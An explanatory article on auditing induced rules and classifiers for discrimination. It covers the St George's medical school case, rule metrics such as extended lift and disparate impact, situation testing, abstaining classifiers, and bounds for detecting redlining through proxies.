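# Auditing Learned Rules for Discrimination Before a Model Is Deployed

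## What learned rules are and what an auditor looks for in them

Auditing learned rules for discrimination means checking whether the if-then statements that a computer has derived from past cases disadvantage people of a particular sex, ethnicity or other legally protected characteristic. The auditor reads these statements before an organisation uses them to make decisions about people. Each one, such as "if no credit history, then refuse", is called an induced rule. Some models consist entirely of such rules. Analysts can also mine rules from a file of old decisions, or extract them from an opaque model, such as a neural network, whose workings nobody can read directly. The concern is that a program that copies unfair decisions will be unfair too.

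### The admissions program at St George's

An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, helped screen written applications to decide whom to interview. He thought a computer could do this faster and more consistently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, about 2,500 people applied each year, three-quarters were rejected at this stage, and about 70 percent of the rest received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote a program to do the same, and in 1979 ran it alongside the human assessors. The program matched their gradings 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 it was screening every application.

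In 1986 two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of discrimination. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St George's medical school*, 1988).

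The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost 3 on average, according to IEEE Spectrum. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes asking the program's operator to score one application twice. The applicant scored 19 when entered as a Caucasian man, which meant an interview, and 37 when entered as a non-Caucasian woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap matches the sum of the two penalties, although a high score was bad in Collier's account, while IEEE Spectrum describes points being taken off.

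*A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reported that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, also gives 60 as an upper limit, but for non-Caucasian candidates alone.

Franglen wrote the program by hand, though some later accounts blur this. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for example, describes the school's old admission files as training data that showed the program which characteristics went with admission. But Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the Commission's description, in which Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and kept "adjusting the program accordingly".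 He put in the negative weights for women and non-white applicants himself, because they made the program match the selectors more closely. A learning algorithm makes the same kind of adjustment automatically, without anyone having to enter a weight for women. The program's high rate of agreement with the selectors persuaded administrators that it could replace them, but the rate also measured how faithfully the program had copied the selectors' prejudice.

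Several people had looked at the program before 1986, but the school kept using it. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that a junior administrator who raised the problem in 1984 was told it should stay confidential. IEEE Spectrum adds that an internal review noticed rules about name and place of birth, and that Franglen assured the reviewers these would have only a marginal effect.

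The school's student numbers looked reassuring as well. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their leftover places, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants. Many of them had got the exam grades and were admitted this way instead. The bias was therefore visible in the program's weights but not in the student numbers.

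### Condition, conclusion and the numbers attached to a rule

Ten invented loan applications are enough to define the basic terms.

| Applicant | Credit history | District | Income | Group | Past decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | north | high | majority | granted |
| 2 | yes | north | low | majority | granted |
| 3 | yes | north | high | majority | granted |
| 4 | no | south | high | majority | granted |
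| 5 | yes | south | low | majority | refused |
| 6 | yes | south | high | minority | granted |
| 7 | yes | south | high | minority | granted |
| 8 | no | north | low | minority | refused |
| 9 | no | south | high | minority | refused |
| 10 | no | south | high | minority | refused |

Take the rule "if no credit history, then refuse". Its condition is "no credit history" and its conclusion is "refuse". Three numbers describe how it fits the table:

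- **Coverage** is the share of records that meet the condition. Applicants 4, 8, 9 and 10 do, so coverage is 40%.
- **Support** is the share of all records that satisfy both condition and conclusion. The lender refused applicants 8, 9 and 10, so support is 30%.
- **Confidence** is the share with the conclusion among the records that meet the condition: three out of four, or 75%.

Support equals coverage times confidence (here, 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). An auditor can also calculate coverage separately for each group. In this example, the groups already differ, since the condition applies to three of the five minority applicants and one of the five majority applicants.

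The last column holds decisions rather than repayments, so a confidence of 75% only describes what loan officers used to do, not whether people without a credit history repay their loans. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* summarises an analysis by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who distinguish this problem, in which the examples record biased decisions, from the problem of a biased sample. Replacing decisions with repayments would only partly correct for the officers' prejudice, because a lender observes repayment only for the people to whom it lent.

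### Trees, ordered lists and unordered sets

A decision tree is a model that asks a series of questions, each answer leading to the next question or to a decision. A common learning method builds it from the top. The method tries every column, keeps the question that best separates grants from refusals, and repeats this inside each branch. If the lender deletes the group column first, the method produces a tree that asks about credit history, then income, then district. Each path from the top to a decision is a rule:

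- If no credit history, then refuse.
- If credit history and high income, then grant.
- If credit history, low income and north, then grant.
- If credit history, low income and south, then refuse.

Every applicant fits exactly one path, so a reader can take each of these rules at face value.

That is not true of an ordered list, where the computer starts at the top and stops at the first rule that matches. This list makes the same ten decisions as the tree:

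1. If no credit history, then refuse.
2. If high income, then grant.
3. If south, then refuse.
4. Otherwise, grant.

The rule "if south, then refuse" decides only applicant 5, although on its own it would refuse all six applicants who live in the south. The rules above it have already decided the other five. The rule's real condition is "credit history, low income and south", and an auditor has to reconstruct that condition before judging the rule.

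The last line is the default rule, which decides every case that no earlier rule matched, here only applicant 2. A default rule includes no reason for its decision, so the more cases it decides, the less an auditor has to examine.

In an unordered set, all the rules apply at once, so they can conflict. Applicant 6 has a high income and lives in the south, so "if high income, then grant" and "if south, then refuse" both match. A simple vote would end in a tie. If the rule with the higher confidence wins, applicant 6 gets the loan, since the income rule has a confidence of 71% on this table and the district rule 50%. An auditor of an unordered set therefore needs to know both the rules and how the system settles conflicts between them.

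### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of that characteristic. Franglen's weights did this, and so did the invented lender. Applicants 4, 9 and 10 are identical except for their group, and only the majority applicant got the loan. If the learning method could use the group column, it would learn two rules for applicants without a credit history, "majority, then grant" and "minority, then refuse". Adding "minority" to the condition of the refusal rule raises its confidence from 75% to 100%. The ratio of the second figure to the first is called the extended lift, a standard score for rules mined from past decisions.

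Deleting the group column prevents that split but leaves proxies. A proxy is a feature that does not record membership in a protected group but correlates with it. District is a proxy in the table, since four of the five minority applicants live in the south, compared with two of the five majority applicants.

A proxy can also be a combination of attributes that nobody would think to check. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that finds a group in its data who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. In the past, 5% of them left without paying debts that averaged €1,000, so the company now asks everyone in the group for a €1,000 deposit, while their neighbours pay €100. The company doesn't know that 90% of the group have dark skin and 95% of the neighbours are white.

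This is indirect discrimination, which is roughly a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Under EU law, a company can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to reach it, so finding a proxy in a rule does not establish that the rule is illegal. An auditor also can't determine intent from the rule's wording, because a company that wanted to exclude dark-skinned customers could deliberately choose the same three conditions, a tactic known as masking.

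The usual first measure of a disadvantage like this is the disparate impact ratio, which is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's. The lender granted loans to two of five minority applicants and four of five majority applicants, so the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign and a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination by itself. The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in hiring guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. When there are few cases, a single decision can change the ratio a lot. Here, one more loan to a minority applicant would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.75.

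Nobody could have calculated this ratio properly for St George's at the time, because it requires the number of applicants from each group and the form did not collect that. The British Medical Journal editorial pointed out that the percentage of non-European students means little unless the percentage among applicants is known, and the Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form. The editorial described it as ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them, but an auditor whose data does not record each applicant's group cannot calculate the ratio properly either.

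### Records, model and surrogate rules

An auditor can examine the training records, the model trained on them, or surrogate rules, which are extracted from an opaque model to imitate its outputs. Audits of these can reach different conclusions about the same lender. Suppose the lender keeps its decision tree secret, and an analyst who sees only the tree's outputs summarizes them as "if no credit history, then refuse; otherwise, grant".

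| What the auditor examines | Minority granted | Majority granted | Disparate impact ratio | Applicants 4, 9 and 10 (differ only in group) | Applicants 2 and 5 (differ only in district) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 4 granted, 9 and 10 refused | 2 granted, 5 refused |
| Tree | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.67 | all refused | 2 granted, 5 refused |
| Surrogate rules | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | all refused | both granted |

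An auditor would report direct discrimination from the records. The tree contains none, because it cannot distinguish applicant 4 from applicants 9 and 10 and refuses all three. Its ratio is better than the lender's old one only because a majority applicant lost a loan; no minority applicant gained one. The ratio is still under 0.8, and the tree also uses district, a proxy. The surrogate rules agree with the tree on nine applicants out of ten (this share is their fidelity), but the applicant they get wrong is the only one the tree refuses because of district, so someone who read only the surrogate rules would conclude that the lender ignores where people live.

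To find out what will happen to future applicants, an auditor examines the model, because it will make the decisions. The records show what a learning method might pick up, and they are the right evidence for whether the old loan officers discriminated. Surrogate rules are a fallback for when nobody can read the model. Collier's test, which changes an applicant's sex and ethnicity and checks whether the score changes, also works on an opaque model, but only if the model takes those characteristics as inputs. This tree doesn't take the applicant's group as an input, so changing it would have no effect and the test would miss the district rule.

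### Unwanted correlations that involve no protected group

Some learned rules are objectionable even though they burden no protected group. Dutch insurers charged customers more for car insurance if their apartment number contained a letter, such as 4A or 20C, presumably because past data linked such addresses to accidents. Apartment numbers are not a protected characteristic, and such a rule could have a disparate impact ratio of 1.

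Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give several reasons why people may still find such rules unfair. The criterion may seem irrelevant, as house numbers do to driving. A rule that is right on average can also be wrong about most of the people it covers. In the electricity example, 95% of those who must pay the high deposit would never have left a debt. A rule can also deepen inequality between rich and poor. An American online store charged more in rural areas, where customers had few other shops nearby. People in large US cities are richer on average, so poorer customers tended to pay the higher prices.

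The two kinds of harm overlap. In many countries, a rule that burdens poor people also burdens ethnic minorities, who are more often poor. Wrong predictions may also fall more heavily on minorities, because a dataset usually holds fewer examples of them and a pattern that is valid for the majority may not hold for them. An auditor should therefore check a rule about house numbers or rural postcodes against the group column before dismissing it as merely odd.

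## Mining past decisions for rules that burden a protected group

When a lender's file records each applicant's group, an auditor can search it for unfair patterns without suspecting a particular one beforehand. A program goes through the combinations of circumstances in the file, finds those in which a protected group did worse than other people in the same position, and prints each as a rule. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) introduced this approach, and *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) set it out in full.

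Searching past decisions for rules can reveal discrimination that an overall comparison misses. A bank may lend to men and women equally often and still turn down nearly every older woman who applies for a car loan. An analyst who already suspects this can test it with ordinary statistics, but there are far too many combinations of age, job, savings and loan purpose to think of each one in advance.

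The decisions can come from loan officers or a computer. In *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) run an automatic decision system on a pool of cases and mine the decisions it returns. An auditor could do the same with a new model before anyone relies on it.

### From a file of decisions to a list of suspect rules

The search has four steps:

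1. The analyst lists the characteristics that might mark out a disadvantaged group. Ruggieri and colleagues worked with the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 bank account holders with good or bad credit ratings. They listed women who are not single, people over 52, foreign workers, and unskilled or unemployed non-residents.
2. A program finds every combination of attribute values that occurs in at least a chosen share of the records. This share is the minimum support.
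3. Each combination that includes an outcome becomes a rule. "Woman, used car, bad rating" becomes "if woman and used car, then bad rating". The program splits the condition into the protected group, A, and everything else, B, which is the context. With C for the outcome, the rule is A, B → C.
4. The program looks up the base rule, B → C, which has the same context and outcome but leaves out the group, and compares the two.

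The comparison in step 4 is the extended lift:

extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) / confidence(B → C)

Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate extended lift with invented figures for New York City. Suppose 25% of all applicants from the city get a bad rating, but 75% of its black applicants do. The context is "lives in New York City", and the extended lift is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Dividing the group's share of the bad ratings by its share of the applicants gives the same number, so a lift of 3 means that black applicants received three times their proportional share of the city's bad ratings.

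The analyst then chooses a threshold, alpha. A rule is alpha-discriminatory if its lift is at least alpha and alpha-protective if its lift is lower, so the New York rule is alpha-discriminatory when alpha is 3. These terms describe only how a rule's lift compares with the analyst's threshold, not whether the rule is illegal.

The protected group in a rule can be one defined by several characteristics, such as older women. Ruggieri and colleagues insisted on this because a combination of characteristics can put people at a disadvantage even when each characteristic alone does not.

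The minimum support also affects which groups can appear in the rules. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, mined 103,481 Chicago-area mortgage applications with a minimum support of 10% and found three rules that ended in denial. All three depended on a high debt-to-income ratio, and none included race, sex or ethnicity. But Black applicants made up only 15.6% of the file, and lenders denied 38.6% of them, so denied Black applicants were about 6% of all records. Lenders would have had to deny almost two-thirds of Black applicants for a rule linking them to denial to reach 10%. Rathod and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was too high for this purpose, but they also take the missing rules to mean that bias works indirectly, through income and debt. That may be true, but the missing rules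 aren't evidence for it, because the threshold alone explains their absence. A lower threshold allows rules about smaller groups, but it also produces many more rules, some of them based on very few people.

### The German credit rules and the test for two-way outcomes

Ruggieri and colleagues report these rules, among others, from the German credit data:

| Context | Protected group | Outcome | Confidence of base rule | Confidence with group | Extended lift |
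|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings not known | Non-single women | Bad rating | 17.8% | 27% | 1.52 |
| Buying a used car | Non-single women over 52 | Bad rating | 16.5% | 100% | 6.06 |
| Buying a used car, no checking account | Non-single women | Good rating | 96.3% | 84.6% | 0.88 |
| Buying a used car, no checking account | Non-single women | Bad rating | 3.7% | 15.4% | 4.15 |

With alpha at 3, the savings rule passes and the rule about older women buying used cars does not. However, the second rule's lift of 6.06 is based on only three women, all of whom had a bad rating.

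That lift is also the highest possible in that context. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rule's confidence, which here is 1 / 0.165, or 6.06. Because this ceiling depends on the base rule, a single alpha is awkward to apply across a whole file. If a lender refuses 40% of the applicants in some context, the lift for refusal can't go above 2.5 even if the lender refuses every member of the protected group, and an auditor with an alpha of 3 would pass the rule. The invented lender's rule about credit history had a lift of 1.33, the maximum for a base confidence of 75%.

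The last two rows of the table describe the same 13 women, of whom 11 had a good rating and two a bad one. The lift is 4.15 for the bad rating, but checking only the good rating could make the difference look harmless, because its lift is 0.88 (85% against 96%). When there are only two outcomes, their confidences add up to 100%, so either lift can be calculated from the confidences for the other outcome. Here, the lift for the bad rating is (1 − 0.846) / (1 − 0.963), which is 4.15 on the unrounded figures. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore call a rule strongly alpha-protective only if the lifts for both outcomes are below alpha.

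This stronger test matters in practice because the mining program may discard the more alarming version of a rule before the analyst sees it. The rule for the bad rating has a support of 0.2%, below the 1% minimum the researchers used in this example, so the program kept only the rule for the good rating. An analyst who applied the plain test to the output would have seen the 0.88 and not investigated further.

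The search can also be reversed to look for favouritism. Women who had recently started a job, owned no known property and had nobody backing their application got a good rating 2.14 times as often as everyone in the same position. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest this might reflect a policy of helping a disadvantaged group. When they replaced the list of protected characteristics with "single man" and "aged 42 to 52", rules ending in a good rating became slightly more common and rules ending in a bad one became much rarer.

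### Choosing how to measure the gap

Extended lift is one of several ways to compare a group with other people. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, compare it with the measures that courts and legal scholars use. If p1 is the refusal rate of the protected group in some context and p2 is the refusal rate of everyone else in it, then:

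- the **risk difference** is p1 − p2, which British law mentions;
- the **risk ratio** is p1 / p2, which the EU Court of Justice has emphasised;
- the **odds ratio** is p1 / (1 − p1) divided by p2 / (1 − p2), which is common in legal research;
- the **disparate impact ratio** is (1 − p1) / (1 − p2), which compares approvals instead of refusals and is the main measure in the United States.

These measures always give the same answer on whether the protected group did worse, but they often differ on where it did worst. They differ in the Chicago mortgage data, where Rathod and colleagues sorted applicants into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, then compared groups within each cluster. The risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios below follow from their denial rates.

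| | Heavily indebted cluster | Upper-middle-income cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants denied | 84.9% | 25.0% |
| White applicants denied | 76.8% | 9.0% |
| Risk difference | 8.1 points | 16.0 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.11 | 2.77 |
| Odds ratio | 1.70 | 3.36 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Under the four-fifths rule, Rathod and colleagues flagged the indebted cluster and marked the upper-middle-income cluster "ok". The other three measures all showed a larger gap in the upper-middle-income cluster, where lenders denied Black applicants almost three times as often as white applicants. The results differ because the four-fifths rule uses the ratio of approval rates. Few heavily indebted applicants are approved, so an eight-point gap lowers the approval rate for the disadvantaged group by a third. Most applicants in the richer cluster are approved, so the two groups' approval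 rates are fairly close in relative terms despite a 16-point gap. Neither result is wrong, but an auditor who reports only one should disclose that choice.

The choice of measure matters more when the list of rules is long, because an analyst can check only the top of it by hand. Pedreschi and colleagues mined the German credit data with a minimum support of 2% and took the top 1,000 rules by each measure. The lists for the risk ratio and the odds ratio overlapped a lot, while those for the risk ratio and the disparate impact ratio overlapped least. An analyst who ranked by the disparate impact ratio would have missed a rule with a risk ratio of 7.8. The highest risk ratio in the data was 9.5, and 2.1 was enough to make the top 1,000 by that measure. The lists overlapped even less when the minimum support was lower.

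Extended lift was an even worse substitute for the risk ratio. Its top 1,000 rules did not include the rule with the highest risk ratio. This happened because the base rule includes the protected group, so a group that makes up most of a context is mainly compared with itself. Suppose a lender refuses 72 of 180 minority applicants (40%) and one of 20 majority applicants (5%). The risk ratio is 8, but the overall refusal rate is 73 out of 200 (36.5%), so the extended lift is only 1.10. An auditor who uses extended lift should therefore also check the refusal rate outside the group, at least in contexts where the protected group is large.

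### When the gap depends on the context

A flagged gap may have an explanation other than discrimination. The usual way to look for one is to compare people who are more alike, which for a mined rule means adding conditions to the context. This can make a gap disappear, and it can also make one appear. Here are two invented lenders, each with 100 minority and 100 majority applicants:

| | Minority refusals | Majority refusals |
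|---|---|---|
| **Lender A**, small loans | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Lender A, large loans | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Lender A, all loans | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| **Lender B**, small loans | 24 of 80 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Lender B, large loans | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Lender B, all loans | 34 of 100 (34%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Lender A refuses minority applicants nearly twice as often as other applicants overall, but it refuses both groups at the same rate for loans of the same size. Its minority applicants ask for large loans more often, and it refuses large loans more often to everyone. Lender B refuses both groups at the same rate overall, but it refuses minority applicants more often for both small and large loans. The overall rates hide this gap because most of its minority applicants ask for small loans, which are easier to get. Statisticians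 call this disappearance or reversal of a gap Simpson's paradox.

A narrower context can hide discrimination. If lender A's staff steer minority customers towards large loans, adding loan size to the context removes the effect of that steering from the comparison. A context that includes a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group can hide discrimination in the same way. The refusal counts would be the same whether loan size explains the gap or is part of the discrimination, so the auditor cannot tell which is true from the counts alone and has to know how applicants came to ask for the loans they did.

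In Chicago the gap remained. In a cluster of 15,680 applicants who were borrowing little relative to the value of their homes, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white ones. Rathod and colleagues conclude that discrimination persists after controlling for income, loan amount and debt. A gap this substantial deserves an investigation, but people in the same cluster can have quite different finances, and the data contains no credit scores, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Differences in credit scores could explain some of the gap or very little of it.

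Regression is the traditional way to hold several factors constant at once, but the analyst must first decide which hypothesis to test. In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, a case study of gender bias, Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013) first mined the data for contexts of possible discrimination, then used regression to test whether each was statistically significant.

Sometimes a pattern appears because the group really did have worse outcomes. Ruggieri and colleagues also mined the records of 827 bank clients, which showed whether each client had repaid a loan. Among people who lived in high-crime districts, had no credit card and had borrowed for 30 to 42 months, clients over 56 had trouble repaying 6.17 times as often as the average. Nobody had discriminated in producing these repayment records, but a bank that turned the pattern into a lending rule would be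 judging older applicants by the average of their age group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The researchers point out that it can be profitable and still illegal, so an innocent explanation for the pattern does not justify a rule built on it.

### Comparing one person with their nearest neighbours

The people in a mined rule's context may differ in ways the rule leaves out. Situation testing starts from one person instead. It takes its name from a legal procedure that compares pairs of people who are similar except for a protected characteristic. Collier's experiment at St George's was a test of this kind. An auditor who has only past records can't resubmit anyone's application, so a program searches those records for similar people.

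For a woman who applied for a loan, the program finds the k women and the k men most similar to her, and subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. Suppose k is 10 and the lender refused seven of the women and three of the men. The difference is 0.4, so if the auditor's threshold is 0.3, her application is a possible case of discrimination.

With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, add a one-sided confidence interval for the difference. The interval's 95% lower limit in this example is 0.06, just above zero. If six women had been refused instead of seven, the limit would fall below zero, and the auditor could no longer rule out chance.

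The program searches inside and outside the group separately because a combined search can miss discrimination. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes a related measure, consistency, that takes the nearest neighbours from any group. If a lender refuses all black residents and accepts all white ones, and each person's nearest neighbours are from their own group, then everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours and the measure shows no discrimination.

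The results depend on how similarity is measured. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the distance from the original 2011 version of the method, which averages the differences over all attributes except the protected ones. A numerical difference counts as a fraction of the attribute's full range, and any mismatch between categories counts as 1. If incomes in a file span $100,000, two applicants whose incomes differ by $10,000 are 0.1 apart on income. Two applicants who want different kinds of car loan are 1 apart on loan purpose, ten times as much, even though a lender might well care more about the income difference.

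One remedy is to learn the weights from data, as an algorithm by Lenders and Calders does, according to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024). Another is to use knowledge of causes. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang et al. (2016) draw a causal network, a diagram of which attributes influence which, and use each attribute's effect on the decision to judge who is similar.

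### Changing what the characteristic has already changed

A more fundamental objection to comparing a woman with men who have the same salary is that her salary may itself reflect discrimination. If women earn less because employers discriminated against them, her male counterpart would have a higher salary, and matching on salary treats the earlier unfairness as a neutral fact. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) contrasts two ways of making the comparison, one that changes only the protected characteristic and one that also changes whatever the characteristic has influenced.

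Alvarez and Ruggieri built the second answer into situation testing. Their method needs a causal model, with equations for how sex affects salary, how salary affects savings, and so on. For each woman, it calculates how far her actual figures are above or below what the equations predict. It then changes her sex to male and recalculates everything that depends on it. In their example, a woman who earns $35,000 would earn $50,796 as a man and have a larger bank balance. The method then compares the women most similar to her with the men most similar to this hypothetical man.

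They tested it on 5,000 invented loan applicants. They took an average of $15,000 off women's salaries and also reduced their bank balances, then approved loans by a formula that used only salary and balance. With k at 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 of the 1,712 women, and the causal version flagged 288, including all 55.

In the extra cases, the bank's formula had refused 92% of the women most similar to the applicant and 99% of the men with similar finances, so ordinary situation testing found no discrimination. The causal version instead uses men similar to the applicant's hypothetical counterpart, who had more money, for comparison, and the formula had refused 5% of them. The formula treated equally rich men and women alike, but it passed on a disadvantage that arose before the women applied. Alvarez and Ruggieri count this as possible indirect discrimination. A bank might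 answer that it lends against the salary a person has. The causal version finds more cases because it uses a broader definition of discrimination, so finding more doesn't show that it is more accurate.

The result is also only as reliable as the causal model. In the loan experiment the model was correct because the researchers had used its equations to generate the data. Nobody can check the equations that way for real applicants. The researchers assume that no unrecorded factor influences several of the attributes at once, and they admit this is hard to test. They describe the model as a view of the problem agreed on with experts and the people concerned, which need not be the only view or the right one.

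The researchers also tested both versions on survey data about 21,790 US law school applicants, again using an admissions formula they supplied themselves. The causal version flagged 256 non-white applicants, while the ordinary version flagged 33. For women, the counts were nearly the same, at 78 and 77.

The law school data also supports the early decision to let rules combine protected characteristics. When Alvarez and Ruggieri ran the causal test separately for race and for sex, they found only eight non-white women who failed both. When they tested non-white women as a single group, they flagged 130. An auditor who checks race and sex one at a time could miss most of these women. Alvarez and Ruggieri say EU law has the same gap, because it recognises discrimination on several separate grounds but not on their intersection.

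### Using mined rules to decide when a classifier should abstain

The early papers used mined rules to examine decisions after they were made, while more recent work uses the rules within the decision process. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, a system built around an abstaining classifier, which is a model that can decline to decide a case and pass it to a person. Such models normally abstain when they are unsure, but IFAC also abstains when a prediction looks unfair.

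To find where a classifier might discriminate, the researchers run it on data it has not seen and mine its predictions for rules. They search each group and each combination of groups separately so that small groups are not at a disadvantage, which avoids the problem in the Chicago study. They measure the gap between a group and other people by the risk difference, not extended lift. If the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of other people with one, the risk difference is 0.5. A rule counts only if the gap is statistically significant and most people outside the group get the opposite prediction.

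When a new case matches one of these rules, IFAC runs a situation test on it. The test compares the recorded outcomes of the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, with those of the ten most similar people outside it. What happens next depends on both fairness and certainty:

| | Classifier is confident | Classifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **No sign of unfairness** | Keep the prediction | Pass the case to a person |
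| **Prediction looks unfair** | Pass the case to a person | Reverse the prediction |

Reversing predictions is the most debatable part of IFAC, because it changes someone's outcome without anyone reviewing the case. The researchers reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain was probably wrong. In their main experiments, they set IFAC to abstain on as many unfair cases as possible and to reverse predictions only after it reached its limit on abstentions.

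In a test on predicting high incomes, IFAC was required to decide about 80% of cases. With a random forest, its accuracy on the decided cases was 80%, compared with 78% for the same model without abstention and 83% for a version that abstained only when unsure. But the version that abstained only when unsure wrongly predicted a low income for high earners much more often among black women than among white men. The gap was 40 percentage points, wider than with no abstention. With IFAC, the largest gap between any two groups was 20 points. On a second dataset, about reoffending in Wisconsin, IFAC was no less accurate than the version that abstained only when unsure, but it narrowed the gaps less than it had on the income data.

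A reviewer who receives a case from IFAC also sees the rule and the neighbours behind it. Lenders and colleagues describe two black women in their thirties who worked in management. The classifier had predicted a low income for both, and the same rule flagged them. In one case, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might reasonably let the prediction stand. In the other, the men matched the woman on education, hours and the other attributes, so a reviewer would have good grounds to overrule the classifier. The researchers worked through these examples themselves and leave it to future user studies to test how reviewers would use such explanations.

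## Rules that name no protected group but still disadvantage one

The searches described so far need data that record each person's group. Many datasets lack this information, sometimes because an organisation deleted it to try to prevent discrimination. But proxies such as neighbourhood remain. If most people in a neighbourhood belong to one ethnic group, a rule about the neighbourhood can disadvantage them about as much as a rule that names their group, as in redlining, where lenders refuse credit by neighbourhood.

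### The redlining bound

Suppose a lender refuses 95% of applicants from one New York neighbourhood and 25% of applicants across the city. The lender's data does not record race, but the census shows 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Ruggieri and colleagues use this invented example to show that an auditor can work out a minimum refusal rate for the neighbourhood's black applicants without knowing which applicants are black.

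Take 100 applicants from the neighbourhood, 80 of them black. The lender accepted only five. Even if all five were black, it refused 75 of the 80 black applicants:

minimum refusal rate = 1 − 0.05 / 0.8 = 0.9375

That is about 94%, or 3.75 times the city's rate, so the extended lift is at least 3.75 when the context is the whole city.

The calculation assumes that the applicants resemble the residents. If black people made up only half of the applicants, their minimum refusal rate would be 90%, which is still very high because the lender refuses almost everyone there. The comparison is with the city rather than with other applicants from the neighbourhood. In the worst case above, the lender refused all 20 applicants who were not black, so they did slightly worse than the black applicants. The burden on black applicants comes from which neighbourhood the lender avoids, and it would exist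 even if the lender treated everyone there alike.

### When the proxy and the group only partly overlap

The redlining example covers only black people who live in that neighbourhood. To draw a conclusion about a whole group, an auditor also needs to know how many of its members have the proxy feature. Ruggieri and colleagues prove a general bound:

conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β1 / β2) × (β2 + γ − 1)

As before, A is the protected group, B the context and C the bad outcome. D is the proxy feature. The other terms are shares of people within the context:

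- **γ** is the confidence of the mined rule, D, B → C. It is the share of people with the proxy feature who got the bad outcome.
- **β2** is the share of people with the proxy feature who belong to the group.
- **β1** is the share of the group who have the proxy feature.

If 100 people have the proxy feature, 100γ of them got the bad outcome and 100β2 belong to the group, so at least 100(β2 + γ − 1) are group members who got the bad outcome. The whole group, including members without the proxy feature, has 100β2 / β1 people. Dividing that minimum number of group members with the bad outcome by the size of the whole group gives the bound in the formula. The bound still holds if the auditor knows only minimum values for β1 and β2. In the redlining example, β1 is 1 because the group consists of black people who live in the neighbourhood.

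The researchers tested the bound on the German credit data by removing the protected characteristics and then checking the result against them. One group consisted of people with a critical credit history, small savings and no checking account who had lived at their address for about three years or more. In this group, 16.7% of people aged 30 or under had a bad rating, compared with 2.7% of the group as a whole. If an auditor knows that 95% of these young people are non-single women, and that 70% of the group's non-single women are young, the bound implies that at least 8.6% of the non-single women had a bad rating. That is 3.19 times the rate for the whole group, slightly below the true figure of 3.37 times.

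That is a close estimate, but it depends heavily on β2. If the auditor could be sure only that 90% of the young people were non-single women, the guaranteed figure would fall from 3.19 to 1.93. Lowering β1 by 5% would reduce it only to 3.03.

The bound is of little or no use in two common situations. If β2 and γ add up to 1 or less, it is zero or negative, because everyone who got the bad outcome could be outside the group. For a rule that refuses 40% of the people it covers, the bound therefore gives no information unless more than 60% of those people belong to the group. The bound is also weak when few members of the group have the proxy feature. If only 10% of New York's black applicants came from the redlined neighbourhood, the minimum refusal rate for all of the city's black applicants would be 9%, far below the overall rate of 25%.

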